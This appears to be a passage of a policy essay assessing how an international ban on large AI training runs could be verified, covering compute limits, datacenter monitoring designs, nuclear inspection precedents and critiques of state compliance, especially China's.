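Distributed training and inference both make it important to know what declared chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, expects states to be able to verify datacenter rules after some years of serious effort. This conclusion already allows for two of the objections, because the report assumes that distributed training works with little loss and that algorithms may improve rapidly. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. Under these assumptions, inspectors must monitor small datacenters as well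 as large ones.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the US research organisation RAND, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, whom they asked to point out errors and omissions. They studied activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A site at the plan's cap falls within that scope, but a site with 100 chips does not. They identified six largely independent ways to check compliance:

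- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence gathering by states.

The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. States could probably defeat the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Scher and Thiergart likewise found that most of the tools they reviewed need years of development. They add that physical access to datacenters can often make up for missing technology, if governments allow it.

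*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, proposes shortening the wait by adding monitoring equipment to existing datacenters. Installation is meant to take weeks or months. Simple devices called network taps would record the data passing between servers. The datacenter's operator would keep the records, and the other state would receive only a hash of each one, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the record's contents but no longer matches if someone alters them.

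Later, the other state would choose a random sample of records. The operator would have to enter them into an isolated computer system, which would rerun the work and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose, such as whether the chips had been training a model. Inspectors would need to catch only one violation across all the random checks to expose a cheat.

Other designs need a chip that both states trust, which is hard when either might have tampered with it during manufacture. Cankaya proposes that each side rely on equipment from its own suppliers, repeat the calculations on different machines and compare the results. Guards and cameras would protect the equipment, and inspectors would check the wiring.

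Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works against a hostile state. Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from a software fault or a random memory error, so the two states would need an agreed procedure for telling accidents from cheating. The system could reveal a forbidden run spread over ten declared sites, but it could not find an undeclared site.

### Why MIRI proposes much lower limits

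MIRI's draft agreement would monitor training above 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. MIRI reasons that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and that a limit set too high could be disastrous. Algorithms would also keep improving before the agreement took effect, so a model trained at the limit would be more capable than one trained with the same compute today. The ban would cover new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but people could keep using existing models.

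The low limit on unmonitored chips in MIRI's draft makes distributed training and better algorithms less of a threat than they are under *A Narrow Path*. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in one year takes about 80,000 H100s. Under *A Narrow Path*, eight sites at the cap could supply them. Under MIRI's draft, a violator would need about 5,000 clusters of the largest size allowed outside monitored facilities, even if coordinating them caused no loss of efficiency. If training became nine times more efficient, one site at the cap would be enough under *A Narrow Path*, but a violator would still need about 550 clusters under MIRI's draft.

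This extra margin requires much more intrusive checks. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could affect universities and medium-sized companies as well as the leading developers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. MIRI's limit is lower than that. These figures include datacenters without AI chips, but inspectors would have to find out which ones had them.

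Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and some researchers would have to answer questions about their work. The draft acknowledges that verification could expose sensitive information and that governments could misuse these powers. It argues that unrestricted research would eventually lead to something worse, because home computers would become powerful enough to be dangerous. It says governments probably could not monitor home computers and would be wrong to try.

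Miotti also argues that early limits would protect privacy, because controlling powerful AI takes more surveillance the further it spreads. The higher limits in *A Narrow Path* would affect fewer people at first. But if algorithms keep improving, regulators will have to lower them towards MIRI's limits and inspect many more sites.

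## Whether states would accept inspection and keep to the agreement

Satellites and spies can work without a government's consent, but most of ControlAI's checks need inspectors to count chips, read records or attach monitoring devices, which they can do only while governments let them in. Phase 1 of the plan depends on governments being willing to admit inspectors for 20 years.

### The Commission, GUARD and sanctions

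The International AI Safety Commission would do the monitoring. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that it would track how much compute each country holds, check that countries enforce the four safety conditions, and confirm that each has its own licensing system. It would also let countries monitor one another. Since national regulators would handle licences and domestic inspections, the Commission would mainly audit governments.

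ControlAI's positive incentive for joining is GUARD, a joint laboratory inspired by CERN, the physics centre that European states fund together. GUARD would do more advanced research than private companies may, under the security used for military secrets. Member countries would share the benefits of any result that proved safe. Some results might go only to their governments, because an AI that designs medicines could also help to design a pathogen. GUARD resembles MAGIC, the consortium in *Taking control*.

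Countries that cheat or refuse to join would face penalties. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement adds narrow cyber and military operations if nothing else works. Miotti thinks that without cooperation, one country would have to force the others to stop, and he warned in the podcast that "forcing a nuclear power is quite tricky".

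| Part of the system | Task | What it needs from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| National regulators | License developers and inspect domestic sites | Evidence that other countries enforce the same rules |
| The Commission | Tracks compute and audits national enforcement | Regulators' records and access to sites |
| GUARD | Does advanced research and shares the benefits | A verified ban on rival projects |
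| Sanctions | Make cheating and staying out expensive | Findings that most members believe |

GUARD could also weaken the ban it supports. A violator's breakout time depends on the best AI available to build on, and GUARD would have the best AI in the world. If someone stole one of its models or leaked a more efficient training method, every country's breakout time would fall.

The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked why a country such as Nigeria should expect to receive the benefits when so much of the research could also do harm. Miotti proposed releasing sensitive results through restricted channels. That limits misuse, but Nigeria would still depend on whoever decides what is safe to share. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, which might win over the industry but would also give the laboratory a commercial reason to hurry.

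Others think the incentives come too late. ControlAI and Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, held a contest in June 2025 to find faults in the plan. One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, concluded that states need more reasons to sign, according to the abstract in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. The reviewer agreed about Phase 0, when countries restrict their own developers. GUARD is not set up until Phase 1.

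David Wood, who chaired a webinar on the plan with Miotti, wrote on dw2 in November 2024 that critics think such agreements would need "an impossible degree of global cooperation" for an implausibly long time. He replies that powerful countries could recognise a shared interest in avoiding a suicidal race. He says the agreement should guarantee a substantial share of the gains from safe AI to countries that give up some of their own ambitions, which would make it more attractive. Wood expects a ban on specific dangerous steps, such as ControlAI proposes, to be easier to agree than a pause on all AI progress, because safe systems must keep improving for there to be gains to share.

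ControlAI has not always presented the deal as one between equals. *A Narrow Path* calls for a response that no state imposes on the rest. But ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the Trump administration, proposed getting countries including China to accept American standards and pay their share of the costs. That may appeal to Washington, but the submission is public and could make China less willing to agree.

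### What the nuclear inspectors' record supports

Miotti's main precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under its standard agreements, a state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors compare the state's records with what they find, take samples, and install cameras and seals. States that accept an additional protocol also let inspectors visit other places at short notice. The agency cannot enter a site by force. It reports violations to its board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

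The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated 335 to 1,325 datacenters above 10 megawatts, so an agency that only enforced the plan's cap could be about the size of the IAEA. They estimated 10,000 to 30,000 sites large enough to need a licence, roughly eight to 23 times as many as the IAEA covers, so the Commission would have to leave most of those to national regulators.

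South Africa is one of the agency's successes. In 1993 its government disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Inspectors went through the production records, visited the former weapons sites and found no sign that the country had kept any material back. But South Africa wanted the world to believe it and opened its sites willingly.

A state can stop cooperating with inspectors, as Iran has. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had still not let inspectors into them. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026) quotes the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, calling access "Iran's legal obligation". Before the bombing, Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to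 EEAS's *EU statement* to the IAEA's board, and the inspectors have since lost track of it.

Iran's stated reason for not allowing normal inspections matters for any plan that relies on force as a last resort. In a February 2026 letter, it called them "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. Iran had let inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once. The strikes may have set back its programme, but they also gave it grounds for keeping inspectors out of the damaged sites, which mattered most.

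A similar gap could give a state enough time to break an AI agreement. In 17 months, about 56,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could finish a forbidden training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Fewer than six sites at the plan's cap could supply them.

Rival powers have accepted very intrusive inspection before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This is probably the best evidence for ControlAI that enemies can agree to inspect each other. But watching the exits wouldn't stop a trained model from leaving a datacenter, because it can be sent over a network.

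### Precedents without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which Miotti also cites, has no inspection regime. Miotti grants that states sometimes break it but points out that biological weapons have seen very little use. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years, which Western governments learned about largely from defectors. The convention helped make these weapons shameful, so it supports ControlAI's hope for a norm against superintelligence, but not the claim that states can verify one another's compliance.

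Miotti cites human cloning as an example of a quick ban on a technology with economic and military value. The ban is not uniform, since the United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning and the UN's 2005 declaration is not binding. Scientists and governments have still held back from human cloning, which many people found repugnant. They gave up little by doing so, because few companies stood to earn much from it and no army depended on it. The case shows that a taboo may take hold early, but not that it would survive a race between great powers.

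Miotti's 2026 article also points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although people once thought non-proliferation hopeless. Inspection can't fully explain this. Deterrence is another explanation, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't open for signature until 1968. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that AI institutions will develop in steps, as the nuclear ones did. The IAEA was founded in 1957, 11 years before the treaty. A similar gap would take up more than half of ControlAI's 20 years.

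The treaty also rests on a bargain that has weakened. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. The latest review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, and BASIC, a British think tank, blames a lack of political will among the nuclear-armed states. GUARD would depend on a similar promise from the strongest members to the others.

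AI is harder to give up than any of these weapons, because companies sell it and ordinary businesses use it. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors therefore can't establish a violation just by finding chips, as they can with sarin, and have to judge how the chips were used. People able to make that judgment are expensive to hire. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also have to revise their procedures every six to 24 months, whereas chemical inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997.

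### The critique from China's political economy

Another entry in the 2025 contest, *Local detours on a narrow path*, examines how China's political incentives would affect the plan. ControlAI's Bilge and Kasten gave feedback on the draft. The paper identifies four places where enforcement could fail even after China had signed.

The critic first questions the plan's reliance on national regulators, which could stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. The plan expects these regulators to be independent of politics, but Chinese regulators are not. In 2020 the securities regulator blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. Central authorities had pushed for this after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation in public. The critic fears that political pressure would instead make an AI regulator lenient,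 so that it would first accept an under-reported training run and eventually overlook a superintelligence project. The Ant case shows that Chinese regulators can be severe when the leadership wants them to be, not that they are lenient, so enforcement would depend on what the leadership wanted.

Local governments might also shield companies that bring them growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The company iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud computing centres in Guizhou already have strong local backing, and their backers could likewise delay an inspection or control what inspectors see.

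Companies could exploit loopholes without help from officials. In the critic's scenario, a laboratory trains several models below the legal threshold, partly on grey-market chips, and merges them after passing an audit. Merging is speculative, but a training run spread over several sites would serve the same purpose. The critic doubts that internal oversight would stop such evasion, citing the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with competitors.

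The last danger is that China's leaders comply while they need foreign chips and leave once they can make their own. The critic expects this to be the biggest challenge. States have abandoned treaties before when their interests changed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia left the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. The last two cases were not about secret cheating, so better detection would not have prevented them. The critic adds that the United States and its AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China.

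The first remedy is to ask for competence, openness and outside supervision instead of independent regulators. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA inspects alongside two Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. That arrangement has a good reputation. An international body could get past local officials by offering equipment and training, which would also let it observe what they do. Taking regular copies of a model's weights, checking training records and building security features into chips would make loopholes harder to use. Party committees inside companies could press for compliance if the Party supported the treaty.

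The nuclear model has a large gap, however, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including China, choose which civil facilities to open to the IAEA and keep their military ones closed. An AI agreement on the same terms would exclude the sites where a government would be most likely to build superintelligence in secret.

The critic wants the agreement to include rewards and penalties from the start, to keep China's leaders in it. The rewards could include advanced chips with built-in controls, senior roles in GUARD and exclusive use of the best tested models. These rewards would also work for other countries, but only while members valued them more than what they could build alone.

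### China's chips in late 2026

The critic assumed in 2025 that China struggled to make the best chips in large numbers. In June 2026 Miotti still relied on much the same premise, writing that Western countries and like-minded democracies control the supply chain for advanced chips.

China is nevertheless working to end its dependence, and chips from the Chinese company Huawei can already run DeepSeek's models. Running a model, called inference, is easier to move to new chips than a large training run. But China could break the agreement without matching Nvidia if it made enough chips for one forbidden run.

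Control of the supply chain gives Western countries leverage only if China has something to lose, but the US Congress is already moving to ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. A ban would slow China's progress now, but it would also remove a reward for signing and give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. A treaty could restore the sales in exchange for inspection. There is no sign of such a bargain yet. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little prospect of an AI arms-control agreement, and Miotti concedes that Washington has very little interest in international cooperation.

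### Freedom and secrecy

Docker also objected that international institutions controlling what everyone on Earth may build would be authoritarian. Miotti replied that nobody is allowed to build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and that this has not led to totalitarian rule. Miotti admits that safety has drawbacks but thinks they grow with delay, because if every house contained something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, people would have to accept far more surveillance than today or risk dying.

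The reply is persuasive as long as dangerous training needs large sites. Once better algorithms force regulators to control smaller computers, the ban will only have postponed the surveillance. Miotti's comparison also leaves out who would hold the new powers. A government that can dissolve an AI company for breaking safety rules can threaten a company it dislikes for other reasons. Giving the Chinese Communist Party a larger role might improve enforcement but would make this danger worse, and the critic is unsure about recommending it.

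Inspection also exposes secrets. IPNDV, an international partnership on verifying nuclear disarmament, describes the same difficulty with warheads, where inspectors need enough evidence that a state has dismantled a weapon but must not learn classified details of its design. The risk is greater with AI in one respect, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while knowing how a warhead works doesn't give an inspector a warhead. An inspector who later takes a better-paid job in the industry could also share a competitor's methods with the new employer.

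Governments already guard advanced AI models closely. According to Miotti, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models earlier in 2026. It would presumably be even less willing to let foreign inspectors study how Anthropic trained them. Counting chips is the easiest check for states to accept because it reveals little secret information, but it can't show what the chips compute. Designs such as Cankaya's are meant to provide that information while letting the operator keep the records and disclose only agreed facts. These designs still require access to the wiring of a working datacenter, which armies may refuse to allow.

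### Inspections that nobody has to request

A government that suspects a violation may not report it. In a proposal published in June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They would have data trigger inspections instead, so that no state has to accuse another.

A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with voluntary reports from operators. An unexplained anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection of the site. Members could still request inspections, and the largest facilities would receive routine visits. The proposal assumes a treaty and leaves open whether the United States and China would sign one.

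Its design draws on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, partly because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. This supports ControlAI's choice of a Commission, although the figures record what states agreed to, not how well it worked. Letting members monitor one another as well would be more unusual, since all ten clauses in the data that protect satellites and other national surveillance from interference come from two-party treaties.

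If anomalies triggered inspections automatically, much of the political argument would happen earlier, when members agreed on what counts as an anomaly. They would have to keep revising that definition as AI changed. If it were too broad, inspectors would enter lawful businesses and expose their secrets, and if it were too narrow, they would miss violations. Power readings are ambiguous, and anyone cheating would not report honestly. A state could refuse to admit the inspectors, as Iran has, but it would find it harder to dismiss an alarm under rules it had accepted than an accusation from a rival.
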